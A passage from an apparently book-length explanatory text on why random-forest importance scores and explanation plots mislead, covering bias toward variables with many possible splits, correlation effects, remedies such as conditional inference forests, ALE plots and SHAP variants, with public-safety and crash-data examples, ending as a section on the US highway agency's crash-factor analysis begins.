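A tree-growing algorithm tries every available split and keeps the best. With k unordered categories, each category can go to the left or the right, which gives 2ᵏ arrangements. Swapping left and right produces the same split, and one of the remaining arrangements leaves a node empty, so the number of real splits is

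2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1

A variable with 20 categories can be split in two in 524,287 ways, and the best of these splits will look predictive even if the variable is pure noise. Suppose each category contains six cases and the outcome is a coin flip. About seven categories will have four or more "yes" cases by chance. Separating those seven from the other 13 gives nodes that are about 73% and 38% "yes", and lowers the Gini index by about 0.055. An irrelevant two-category variable has only one possible split, which lowers the index by about 0.004 on average. Even a two-category variable that moves the chance of a "yes" from 40% to 60% lowers it by only about 0.02, so the tree would split on the 20-category noise variable instead.

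This doesn't explain why impurity importance failed with the strongest effect, which lowers the index by about 0.08 and should often determine the first split. Li and Melikechi (2026) explain this in *Just add noise*. After a tree splits on a yes-or-no variable, every case in each new node has the same value for it, so the tree can't split on it again further down. But the tree keeps splitting until its nodes are pure, and the credit for those later splits goes to variables that still have cut points.

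In the simulation, the index starts near 0.5. If a tree splits on the informative variable first, that variable is credited with about 0.08. The four irrelevant variables share the other 0.42, or more than 0.10 each.

Collecting more data does not solve the problem. A node with n cases has n − 1 possible cut points on a continuous variable, but only one on a yes-or-no variable. Li and Melikechi prove that when no variable is related to the outcome, the chance that the first split uses a continuous variable approaches 100% as the number of cases grows. Their proof leaves out the random sampling of cases and variables that forests add, but they found the same bias in simulations with full forests.

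### Sampling with replacement, and scoring on the training cases

Two other features of random forests add to the bias. The first is that each tree trains on cases drawn with replacement. Strobl and colleagues ran a standard test of association on unrelated variables before and after such a draw. Before the draw, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. Afterwards they shifted towards zero, as if the variables were related, and the shift was largest for variables with many categories. When a category has only six cases, leaving one out and including another three times can greatly change the category's share of "yes" cases.

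A larger data set doesn't remove this effect, but drawing a smaller sample without replacement for each tree does. Strobl and colleagues drew 63.2% of the cases. In ordinary forests, sampling this way made almost no difference, because the bias in choosing splits was much stronger than the sampling effect.

The second feature affects only impurity importance, which scores each split on the same cases the algorithm used to choose it. Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, compare this to judging a model by its error on the training data. A chosen split always appears to help on those cases, so even useless variables accumulate positive scores. Zhou and Hooker added a column of random numbers to census records and grew a forest to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Impurity importance ranked the random column third out of 14.

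The problem is worse in deep trees, whose lowest splits separate only a handful of cases. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, prove, for irrelevant variables that are independent of the relevant ones, that their total expected importance is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, n the number of cases, p the number of variables, m the smallest number of cases allowed in a final node, and C a constant. Classification forests usually grow their trees until the nodes are pure, so m can be as small as 1.

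Permutation importance avoids this second problem because it uses out-of-bag cases, but it still depends on which variables the trees split on. Shuffling a variable that appears near the top of many trees affects many predictions. By chance, those changes may make the predictions noticeably better or worse, which explains the wide spread of scores in the first experiment.

### Street names, police beats and dates

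Public-safety records contain this mixture of variables. For example, a city that wants to know which crashes turn out to be severe might have a column for whether the intersection had a traffic signal, which offers one split. A column with 20 police beats offers 524,287. A year of dates offers up to 364, and a few hundred street names offer more splits than any computer could try one by one.

Suppose traffic signals make severe crashes less likely and street names are irrelevant. Impurity importance could still rank street name first and signals last. The city might then spend its money on a few supposedly dangerous streets and conclude that signals hardly matter. But some streets really are more dangerous than others, so the city can't simply dismiss a high score for street name. It needs a measure that distinguishes real differences between streets from a score inflated by the number of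 possible splits.

Philadelphia's live tool used ZIP code, a variable with many possible splits. If software treats the city's 47 residential ZIP codes as unordered categories, it can split them into two groups in about 70 trillion ways.

How the software handles categories affects the scores. Zhou and Hooker explain that the randomForest package in R searches over every grouping of categories, while scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, requires analysts to turn categories into numbers first. One way is to give each category its own yes-or-no column, which avoids the enormous number of groupings but still gives a variable with 20 categories 20 chances to produce a good split. Zhou and Hooker encoded their simulated categories this way, added up the scores of each variable's columns, and found that variables with more categories still scored higher.

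### Remedies and their costs

**Conditional inference forests** choose which variable to split before choosing where to split it, while ordinary trees make both choices together. At each node, the algorithm tests every candidate variable for association with the outcome, using a test that accounts for the number of categories. It then finds the best split on the variable with the strongest evidence of association. If no variable passes the test, it leaves the node unsplit. Montgomery County used a forest of this kind to screen variables in its search for dangerous intersections.

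Conditional inference forests take longer to compute than ordinary ones. On a genetic data set with 876 cases, Strobl and colleagues needed 4.8 seconds for a conditional inference forest without replacement and about 0.2 seconds for an ordinary forest. The difference is trivial for a small table but becomes a burden with many cases or variables. An analyst must also sample without replacement, since Strobl and colleagues found that some bias remained when they sampled with replacement.

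**Corrected impurity importance** estimates how much a variable would score by luck and subtracts it. In *The revival of the Gini importance?*, Nembrini, König and Wright (2018) give each variable a shuffled copy with the same values but no connection to the outcome. A variable's score is the total gain from splits on the real variable minus the total gain from splits on its copy. An irrelevant variable should do about as well as its copy, so its score averages zero.

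The correction is fast. On records of 364 people with 380,157 genetic markers each, the ordinary impurity scores took about 7 minutes, the corrected ones 9 minutes, and permutation importance 6 hours. However, the forest wastes some of its splits on shuffled copies of the variables, which can make its predictions worse. Nembrini and colleagues therefore recommend growing a separate forest for prediction, which means the scores describe a different forest from the one an agency would use.

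**Held-out scoring** keeps the original forest and grades its splits on out-of-bag cases. It isn't enough to recalculate the drop in the Gini index on those cases, because almost any split lowers the index on whatever data it divides. Zhou and Hooker instead combine the shares from both sets of cases:

G′ = 1 − p₁p₁′ − p₂p₂′

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of "yes" and "no" among a node's training cases, and p₁′ and p₂′ are the shares among its held-out cases. Suppose a split divides an evenly mixed node into two nodes of equal size, one 80% "yes" and the other 20%. The ordinary index falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If the held-out cases in both nodes are evenly mixed, G′ stays at 0.5 and the split scores 0. If they repeat the 80% and 20% pattern, it scores 0.18. If the pattern is reversed, it scores −0.18.

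Li and colleagues derive a similar measure in a different way. They show that a variable's impurity importance equals the covariance between the outcome and that variable's contribution to the predictions. Their correction is to calculate this covariance on out-of-bag cases. Both corrections need little extra computing.

The held-out cases must be truly separate from the training cases, though. If a road appears once for each year, as the same people appeared several times in Philadelphia's data, the street name can gain importance by identifying a road whose records from other years were used to train the tree.

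Adding noise is the simplest proposal. Li and Melikechi add a tiny random number to every value of a categorical variable, so that 0 and 1 become, say, 0.00003 and 0.99996. The original categories remain easy to separate, but the variable now has as many cut points as a continuous one. On 51 data sets, this left prediction errors essentially unchanged. Irrelevant variables can still gain importance by chance, but every variable now has the same opportunity to do so. The method also requires numerical codes, and coding police beats as numbers gives them a meaningless order.

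**Tests against shuffled outcomes** check whether a score is higher than chance would produce. An analyst shuffles the outcome column, grows a new forest, records every variable's score, and repeats this many times. If 9 of 999 shuffles give the police beat a score at least as high as its real one, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01. A variable with many possible splits also gets high scores in the shuffled data, so it needs a higher real score to reach the same p-value.

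Every shuffle needs a new forest. Nembrini and colleagues took 7 minutes to grow one forest on their genetic data, so 1,000 shuffles would take about five days. They describe a faster test that uses the negative scores in a single forest to estimate how much scores vary by chance, but it works only when the table has many irrelevant variables. Most agencies' tables have too few columns for this test, but their forests are usually quick enough to regrow for each shuffle.

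A test like this can help an agency discard variables, but it doesn't rank the remaining ones by importance. With 30,000 cases, as in Philadelphia's training data, even a very weak association can be statistically significant.

Growing more trees makes importance scores more repeatable but does not remove the bias. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026) note in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* that importance scores generally need many more trees to stabilise than predictions do. Strobl and colleagues also advise repeating the analysis with different random seeds. Neither step shows how much the ranking would change with a different set of records.

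### How the measures compare

Li and colleagues compared the measures on simulated data with 50 variables, each with between 2 and 51 distinct values. The only five variables that affected the outcome were among the ten with the fewest values. The table shows the chance that a relevant variable scored higher than an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Fully grown trees | At least 100 cases per final node |
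|---|---|---|
| Ordinary impurity importance | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Impurity importance corrected with shuffled copies | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Impurity importance on held-out cases (two versions) | 0.72 and 0.76 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Permutation importance | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 0.55 | 0.68 |

With fully grown trees, ordinary impurity importance did much worse than guessing, but requiring larger final nodes fixed most of the problem. Permutation importance also did badly, but because the effects were too weak for the forest to predict well. Shuffling a variable therefore could not lower the forest's accuracy much.

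The result for SHAP values suggests that analysts may not avoid the bias by using them. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, a 2026 review, also lists SHAP among the affected methods and reports that the bias extends to other tree-based models. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) tests a more cautious version of SHAP that penalises unstable scores. This version lowered the scores of irrelevant variables with many values, but the paper does not claim that it removes the bias completely.

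Li and Melikechi ran a newer comparison with 25 continuous and 25 yes-or-no variables, and five of each kind were relevant. In the simplest setting, ordinary impurity importance ranked a relevant variable above an irrelevant one 80% of the time. Conditional inference forests and Zhou and Hooker's correction both reached 92%, and adding noise reached 94%. For boosted trees, adding noise made little difference to the ranking.

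They also analysed records of 306 bladder cancer patients, with 425 variables. Doctors know that cancer stage strongly predicts survival, but it has only three values in these data. Across 50 runs, its median rank was 36th with ordinary impurity importance and about 40th with a conditional inference forest. With Zhou and Hooker's correction, its median rank was 2.5, but the middle half of the runs ranged from first to eighth. Adding noise put it first in nearly every run.

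These results come from researchers testing their own proposals, and each proposal tends to do best in its authors' comparison. In a more practical test, *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (Milletich, Downes and colleagues, 2026) ranked variables with 17 methods, trained standard models on the top 5 to 100, and compared the predictions on 22 classification data sets. The researchers' own version of the conditional inference forest came fourth. An ordinary random forest with impurity importance came fifth, and permutation importance thirteenth.

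So a biased ranking can still be useful for choosing which columns to feed into a model. A list of the top 25 variables may include the useful ones even if their order is wrong. Such a list helps little if a city wants to know whether signals matter more than street names, because that depends on the order. Milletich and colleagues also tested data in which they knew which variables were informative. The variable that their forest ranked first was informative in only 64% of the classification tests.

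None of these corrections fully deals with correlation between variables, which Foote and Krizanc (2025) identify in *TRIP* as a separate reason permutation importance can mislead.

### What the software reports

Many analysts get impurity importance without choosing it. Zhou and Hooker reported in the 2020 revision of their paper that it was the default for almost every tree-based model in scikit-learn. In 2026, Li and Melikechi still used scikit-learn's forests with default settings as the uncorrected baseline. The randomForest package in R provides both impurity and permutation importance. By default, it divides the permutation score by a measure of the score's variability. Strobl and colleagues advise against interpreting the size of the result because it depends on the number of trees. The R package ranger offers the correction by Nembrini and colleagues, and shows a warning when users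 try to predict with the corrected forest.

An agency that receives a ranking labelled only "feature importance" can ask its analysts to add a column of random numbers and rerun the analysis. If the random column ranks near the top, as one did with the census records, the agency should not use that ranking to decide which variables matter.

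## What correlated variables do to importance scores and plots

A column of random numbers can reveal the bias towards variables with many splits, but not the errors that come from correlation, because the random column is unrelated to every other variable. Public-safety records contain many correlated variables. Motorways, for example, have high speed limits, several lanes and heavy traffic, and the US highway agency's crash data include many overlapping census variables.

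In the 2019 preprint that described the bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch also tested how correlation affects permutation importance and partial-dependence plots. They published the final version with Siyu Zhou in 2021 as *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

### Ten variables with known effects

Hooker and Mentch generated their data from a formula, so they knew how much each of ten variables mattered:

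y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise

Each variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coefficients alone determine the correct ranking. The first five variables should tie, x₉ and x₁₀ should rank above them, and x₆ should rank last. All the variables are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation the researchers could set. They trained a random forest, a small neural network and an ordinary linear regression on 2,000 cases, and repeated the exercise 50 times.

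When x₁ and x₂ were independent, all three models ranked the variables correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regression still did, but the forest and the neural network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, which has a larger coefficient. Shuffling therefore produces this error only when variables are correlated and the model is flexible, and flexibility is the usual reason for choosing a forest.

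In a second version, x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, so they should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. In small samples, even a mild correlation lifted them above those three, especially in the out-of-bag scores that forest software reports. Larger samples corrected the ranking when the correlation was mild, but when it was strong, x₁ and x₂ still ranked too high with 5,000 cases.

The partial-dependence plots went wrong in a different way for each model. A forest predicts averages of its training cases, so its curves flatten near the lowest and highest values of a variable. At a correlation of 0.9, the curve for x₁ flattened less and came closer to the true straight line. The curves for the independent variables still flattened, so a reader comparing them would think x₁ had a stronger effect than x₃. The neural network's curves varied more from one simulated data set to the next.

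### Roads that do not exist

Suppose every motorway in an agency's records has a limit of 70 mph and every residential street a limit of 25. Shuffling the limits produces motorways with a limit of 25, and the forest has to extrapolate to predict crashes on them because its training data contains no such roads. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

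A linear regression extrapolates by extending its straight line, which was correct in these simulations. A tree can only return the average of some group of training cases. Suppose 10% of motorways and 2% of residential streets have a severe crash, and the speed limit makes no difference. If shuffling gives a motorway a residential limit of 25, trees that split on road type still predict 10%, while trees that split on the limit predict 2%. A forest with equal numbers of both predicts 6%, which is wrong for both road types. Because shuffling changed the forecast, the speed limit gets an importance score even though it has no effect.

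Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in a simulation where the outcome depended only on x₁, and x₂ was irrelevant but had a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They grew 100 forests on 200 cases each. Where there were data, the forests' predictions roughly followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one variable was high and the other low, the predictions depended on both. Shuffling x₂ moved many cases into those corners, so x₂ appeared to matter.

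### The linear case

The arithmetic is simplest in an accurate linear model, where extrapolation adds no error. Let b be the variable's coefficient, V its variance, and R² the share of that variance that the other variables can predict. The three importance measures below use mean squared error as the loss. The numbers assume b = V = 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one other variable, so R² is 0.81.

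| Measure | Formula | Value | The question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2b²V | 2 | How much worse would this model predict if the column held values from random cases? |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2b²V(1 − R²) | 0.38 | How much worse would it predict if the column held wrong values that fit the rest of each record? |
| Drop-and-refit importance | b²V(1 − R²) | 0.19 | How much worse would a new model predict without the column? |

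Shuffling replaces a case's value x with another case's value x′, which moves the prediction by b(x′ − x). The squared difference between two random draws averages 2V, so the error rises by 2b²V, whatever the correlation. Conditional permutation draws x′ only from cases that are alike on the other variables. The variance among those cases is V(1 − R²), so the error rises by 2b²V(1 − R²). A model retrained without x estimates it from the other variables and misses only the part they can't predict. Its error rises by half as much as under conditional permutation because it uses the average of the plausible values instead of a random one.

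Relying on low drop-and-refit scores can be dangerous when several variables have them. If the other variable also has a coefficient of 1, dropping either one raises the error by 0.19, but dropping both raises it by 3.8, the variance of their sum. If an agency discarded both because each looked dispensable, the error would rise by 20 times what either score suggested. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of variables together and retrain.

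*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) extends the theory to any number of equally correlated variables. The square root of permutation importance is proportional to the regression coefficient when the variables share a common scale. The square root of a version of drop-and-refit importance is proportional to the t-statistic, which regression tables use to show how clearly a variable has an effect of its own. For two variables, the drop-and-refit formula reduces to b²V(1 − R²). The drop-and-refit result relies on a conjecture, based on simulations, about how much of a removed variable's coefficient the others absorb.

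The researchers checked the theory on simulated data with 3 to 12 variables and 20 to 2,000 cases. Linear regressions matched it almost exactly once the researchers corrected for small samples. Forests followed the same trends less closely. Their retraining scores tended to be lower than the theory predicts when correlation was weak and higher when it was strong. An agency can therefore use the formulas to anticipate whether its forest's scores will rise or fall, but not by how much.

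### How correlated variables share the splits

Extrapolation explains how an irrelevant variable gains importance, but Hooker and Mentch say it doesn't fully explain why both x₁ and x₂ gained importance in their first experiment. The way trees grow also contributes. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly identical, then x₁ + x₂ is nearly 2x₁, so a split on either variable captures the effects of both and looks about twice as useful as a split on x₃. As Bladen and colleagues explain, the algorithm considers one variable at a time, so it tends to choose x₁ or x₂ for the early splits. When two positively correlated variables have opposite effects, each variable's effect partly cancels the other's, and the forest understates both.

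*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) separates two mechanisms that raise the importance scores of correlated variables. Tree building favours these variables, and unrestricted shuffling of their values raises their scores further.

Sharing an effect among correlated variables can also lower their scores. Suppose an agency records traffic in four nearly identical columns, for weekday, weekend, summer and winter counts. If the forest spreads a total coefficient of 1 evenly over them, each column has a coefficient of 0.25 and a permutation importance of 2 × 0.25² = 0.125. An unrelated variable with a coefficient of 0.5 scores 0.5, four times as much as each traffic column. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) likewise reports that scores depend on how many variables are in a correlated group, and that a strong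 predictor can score below a weaker one.

Correlation tends to raise the importance scores of variables that have separate effects in the same direction, and to lower the scores of variables that repeat the same information. In boosted trees, how importance is split among correlated variables also depends on the order of the trees.

*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes detecting the variables correlated with the one of interest and removing them before computing its score. The other three columns would then no longer lower the winter count's score. But each of the four columns would get credit for the whole signal, so an agency that added up their scores would count traffic four times.

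### Conditional permutation and retraining

For the eight road segments in the fictional table, ordinary shuffling gave traffic an importance of 0.3125. Conditional permutation here shuffles traffic only among segments with the same number of lanes. The two-lane segments all carry 8,000 vehicles or fewer and the four-lane segments all carry at least 12,000, so this shuffling never moves a segment across the tree's threshold of 10,000. No prediction changes, and traffic scores 0. The speed limit still scores 0.25, because both high and low limits occur on four-lane roads.

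Traffic's score of 0 means that it adds nothing once the number of lanes is known, even though traffic is half of the tree's rule. When other variables completely determine a variable, conditional permutation leaves that variable's values unchanged, so its score must be 0 however heavily the model relies on it.

Real records rarely contain enough identical cases to shuffle within groups. A common substitute is to predict the variable from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among cases, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still create impossible values. With two variables that range from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range. They instead convert each variable to a bell-shaped scale by rank, shuffle the errors on that scale, and convert back, so no value can leave the observed range. They prove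 that the new data exactly follow the original distribution if the variables have a particular form of dependence called a Gaussian copula. An agency would have to check whether its own data come close to that form.

Foote and Krizanc add that the standard conditional method for forests works well up to about 500 cases but becomes too slow for large data sets. Philadelphia trained its homicide forest on 30,000 cases.

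Retraining avoids impossible cases, since every model predicts only for real records. Hooker and Mentch compared four measures that use retraining, conditional permutation or both. All four ranked the ten variables in much the same order, and ranked x₁ and x₂ lower as the correlation grew. By the linear formula, x₁ scores about a fifth as much as x₃ at a correlation of 0.9, which puts it below x₇, a variable with half its coefficient. This score correctly measures what x₁ adds to the other variables, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how strongly the outcome responds to x₁.

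Burk and colleagues treat scores for a fitted model and scores for a learning method as estimates of different quantities. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this overstates the difference. They prove that, with squared error and a perfect model, conditional permutation importance is exactly twice drop-and-refit importance, as in the linear case, so both estimate the same property of the data. In their tests on bicycle rentals, the two gave similar rankings, but the drop-and-refit scores varied more from run to run. An agency that can simulate one variable from the others well may therefore get steadier results from conditional permutation.

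### A test for extrapolation

An analyst can also check whether shuffling a variable makes the forest extrapolate before running a slower measure. Foote and Krizanc designed the TRIP test (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation) for this. A tree extrapolates when a case lands in a final node with training cases very different from it.

TRIP adds a column of random numbers to the data and trains a forest. It then shuffles one variable and measures the average distance between each case and the training cases that share its final nodes. It does the same after shuffling the random column, which can't create impossible combinations because the column is independent of everything else. TRIP then tests whether the first set of distances is larger than chance would produce by randomly swapping the two distances within each case, recalculating the average difference, and repeating this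 many times.

In simulations with 500 cases and eight variables, two of which had a correlation of 0.75, TRIP's p-values for the correlated pair were at most about 0.0002. For the other six, the median was above 0.5. TRIP also detected a pair that a table of correlations would have missed, the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which are uncorrelated but closely dependent. For a group with correlations of only 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and the importance scores rose little.

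The evidence that TRIP finds *unreliable* scores is weaker. Foote and Krizanc treat conditional permutation importance as the true value and anything above it as inflation. But in the linear case the ordinary and conditional scores are 2 and 0.38 even though the model is perfect and extrapolates correctly, so a gap can arise because the two scores measure different things. TRIP's distances show that a forest is predicting for unfamiliar cases, which is a good reason to distrust a score, but they don't measure how wrong the score is.

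The test also fails when there are many variables, because all distances become similar. Foote and Krizanc saw the p-values of dependent variables rise as they increased the number of variables from 10 to 250. They suggest first combining the variables into a few summary components. An agency would then have reliable scores for the components, but the components may be harder to connect to anything it can inspect or repair.

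### Curves that stay close to the data

Partial-dependence plots need a different remedy because they have to show how the prediction changes with the variable. One option is to draw the individual conditional expectation curves instead of their average, because the average can hide large effects.

*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (Khan, Saarela and Kustra, 2025) includes a simulation in which raising one variable by 1 adds 2 to the outcome in half of the cases and subtracts 2 in the other half. An accurate partial-dependence plot would be flat because these effects average to zero. The individual curves would form two groups, one rising and one falling. The variable's true permutation importance is 8, from the formula 2b²V, where the coefficient b is 2 or −2 and the variance V is 1.

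Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing each curve as a solid line only over the values that are plausible for that case. The curve for a motorway might be solid from 55 to 70 mph, and the curve for a residential street from 20 to 30. In their simulations, the forest's curves were reasonably accurate where the data supported them and could be far off elsewhere. But to decide which values are plausible, an analyst again needs a model of how the variables depend on each other.

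Hooker and Mentch warn against averaging only the solid parts. The average at 25 mph would then come from residential streets and the average at 70 from motorways, so the plot would show every difference between the two kinds of road as an effect of the speed limit. In the linear example with two coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the resulting line would have a slope of about 1.9 instead of 1.

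Accumulated local effects plots, or ALE plots, solve this problem by averaging changes in the prediction instead of its level. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed them as a replacement for partial-dependence plots. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Divide the variable's range into intervals.
2. For each case in an interval, predict the outcome twice, with the variable set to the upper and the lower end of that interval and everything else unchanged, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
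3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the whole curve so that it averages zero.

Before the shift, the height of the curve at the end of interval K is

ALEⱼ = Σ (1/nₖ) Σ [f(xᵢ with variable j set to zₖ) − f(xᵢ with variable j set to zₖ₋₁)]

The first sum runs over intervals 1 to K and the second over the nₖ cases in interval k, whose ends are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ.

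The traffic column of the road table can be divided into intervals of 3,000 to 7,000, 7,000 to 13,000 and 13,000 to 20,000 vehicles. Only the middle interval contains the tree's threshold. It holds segments D and E, which both have limits above 40 mph, so raising their traffic from 7,000 to 13,000 changes both predictions from no severe crash to a severe crash. The ALE curve therefore rises by 1 there and is flat elsewhere. The partial-dependence plot rose by only 0.625 because its calculation also moved roads with low limits across the threshold. ALE never tests segment A, a fast road with 3,000 vehicles a day, at more than 7,000.

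ALE plots are also quick to compute. For one variable, they need two predictions per case, while a partial-dependence plot needs one per case for each point on the curve. With 30,000 cases and 50 points, the ALE plot needs 60,000 predictions and the partial-dependence plot needs 1.5 million.

The ALE curve depends on the choice of intervals. If the middle interval ended at 15,000 vehicles, it would also include segment F, which has a low limit, and the curve would rise by 2/3 instead of 1. Narrow intervals contain few cases and give noisy averages, while wide ones move cases further from their real values. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore count ALE plots among the methods that can still extrapolate, although less than partial-dependence plots do. If no road has a limit between 30 and 55 mph, some interval has to span that gap.

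An ALE plot keeps the effects of other inputs out of a variable's curve, but if the forest has credited x₂ with part of the effect of x₁, the curve for x₂ will include that mistake. *Interpret-able feedback for AutoML systems* (2021) therefore goes too far when it describes ALE plots as eliminating the impact of correlated features. People who want to hide how a model behaves can also deliberately make plots of this kind misleading.

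### True to the model or true to the data

These technical choices reflect a disagreement about what an explanation should describe, which researchers have debated mostly in relation to SHAP values. To compute these values, software predicts a case as if some of its variables were unknown, filling in the missing values from other cases. The *interventional* version draws them from all cases, as ordinary shuffling does, while the *observational* version uses only cases that match on the known variables, as conditional permutation does.

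Segment E in the road table shows the difference. The tree predicts a severe crash there (a value of 1), and its average prediction is 0.25, so the contributions of the three variables add up to 0.75. The calculation below treats traffic and the speed limit only as above or below the tree's thresholds.

| Variable | Interventional SHAP value | Observational SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.438 | 0.183 |
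| Speed limit | 0.313 | 0.383 |
| Lanes | 0 | 0.183 |

People who want explanations to be true to the model would choose the interventional values. The tree never uses the number of lanes, so changing that number could not alter its prediction for segment E, and crediting lanes with 0.183 misdescribes how the model works. This error would matter to a person contesting a forecast, who might spend weeks correcting a record that had no influence on it, and to an auditor checking whether a model takes a forbidden variable as an input.

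Those who want explanations to be true to the data can reply that the tree uses traffic instead of lanes only because that column came first in the table. Swapping the two columns would move the whole 0.438 from traffic to lanes without changing the prediction for any segment, so we learn little about roads from the score. The interventional values also depend on predictions for slow, empty roads with heavy traffic filled in, where nobody has checked the model. They also give a score of 0 to a protected attribute that the model uses only through a proxy, such as an address.

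*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen et al., 2020) uses two real applications to argue that neither the interventional nor the observational version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the purpose. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends the interventional version for models that use few variables and the observational version when inputs are highly correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the question a source of controversy.

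For a public agency, Chen and colleagues' position seems right, because reviewing a piece of software and studying crash records are different tasks.

Older papers on forests disagree in the same way. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) found that correlated variables got a larger share of permutation importance when they were related to the outcome, but had no advantage when no variable was related to it. They thought this could be useful in genetics, where a cluster of high scores may help to locate the gene responsible. A 2014 letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, says that giving a high score to a variable with no effect of its own is "not outright wrong", though it will surprise people used to regression coefficients.

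### What an irrelevant variable scores

Reyero Lobo and colleagues require, at minimum, that a measure give a variable a score of zero if and only if the variable adds nothing to the others. They checked which measures meet this requirement in theory, including SAGE, which uses the Shapley formula to divide a model's accuracy over all cases among its variables.

| Measure | Zero exactly when a variable adds nothing? |
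|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Yes |
| Conditional permutation importance | Yes |
| Drop-and-refit importance | Yes |
| SAGE, missing values drawn from all cases | Yes |
| SAGE, missing values drawn from matching cases | No |
| Accuracy of a model that uses the variable alone | No |

The second kind of SAGE is true to the data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues generated 10,000 cases in which the outcome depended on one variable, while a second variable had no effect but had a correlation of 0.6 with the first. This kind of SAGE gave the second variable a clearly positive score.

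Permutation importance passes because the best possible predictor ignores a variable that adds nothing, so shuffling that variable can't change its predictions, even when it creates impossible cases. In simulations with 5,000 cases and ten variables, the boosted trees were close enough to this ideal that an irrelevant variable scored about zero.

Hooker and Mentch's forests gave importance to an irrelevant variable, which seems to contradict this result. But those forests had only 200 cases and a correlation of 0.9, while neighbouring variables in the newer simulations had a correlation of 0.6. With less data and stronger correlation, a forest is further from the best possible predictor. The newer result also assumes that no variable is an exact function of the others, so it doesn't apply to the motorways that all have a limit of 70. It concerns only whether irrelevant variables get zero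 importance, so two relevant variables can still be ranked in the wrong order.

The comparison is harder to judge on real data. Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat the year as irrelevant in a set of bicycle rentals because the measures that meet their requirement gave it a score of about zero. Hooker and Mentch, using rental data from the same source, worried that ordinary permutation importance would lead analysts to select temperature instead of the year. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also added an artificial variable, which gave the same result. This is better evidence because they knew the variable was irrelevant.

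Reyero Lobo and colleagues also know of no fully valid test of whether a permutation score differs from zero. An ordinary t-test produces too many false positives, particularly when correlation is high. An agency that finds a small positive score for a correlated variable therefore can't easily tell whether the variable adds anything.

Even a perfect importance score would describe a causal effect only under much the same conditions as a partial-dependence curve, such as having a record of every confounder. Khan and colleagues prove that when those conditions hold, permutation importance is an average of squared causal effects. One condition is that every combination of values can occur, and strong correlation undermines it. If no motorway has ever had a limit of 25 mph, the records contain no evidence of what such a limit would do there, and neither conditional shuffling nor retraining can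 supply it.

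## The US highway agency's search for factors that contribute to crashes

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) advises US states on how to make roads safer. FHWA's *Contributing Factors for Focus Crash and Facility Types* (2020) uses random forests to search for the features of roads and their surroundings that accompany severe crashes. FHWA wanted the explanations themselves, because states would use them to choose road treatments, whereas Philadelphia's probation department wanted forecasts and looked at the explanations mainly for reassurance. FHWA's quick reference guide of the same title (2020) puts the results into tables for state and local engineers.

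### Treating roads before they have crashes

Highway agencies have traditionally made safety improvements at places where many crashes have occurred. But fatal crashes are scattered over thousands of miles of road, and few places have several. Engineers call the alternative the systemic approach. An agency identifies features that accompany a type of crash and makes an inexpensive improvement wherever it finds them, even on roads with no recorded crashes.

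FHWA's guide uses a $3 million budget to illustrate how small improvements at many sites can prevent more crashes than large projects at a few. The money could build three roundabouts at sites that average 20 crashes a year each. If each roundabout prevented 40% of the crashes at its site, there would be 24 fewer crashes a year. The same money could pay for $6,000 packages of improvements at 500 intersections that average three crashes a year each. If the packages prevented only 5% of those crashes, there would be 75 fewer a year.

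The guide assumes both percentages. With 1,500 crashes a year at the 500 intersections, the packages are the better option only if they prevent more than 1.6% of those crashes. A treatment that prevented no crashes would waste the whole budget, however well the agency had chosen the sites.

### Seventeen kinds of crash

FHWA first counted fatal and serious-injury crashes to find the most common combinations of crash and road. It settled on 17.

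| Place | Kinds of crash | Number | Source of the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural two-lane roads, away from intersections | Run-off-road, lane-departure, head-on and rollover crashes, each on curves and on straight sections; angle crashes on straight sections | 9 | Ohio and Washington |
| Intersections | Angle crashes at six kinds of intersection | 6 | California and Ohio |
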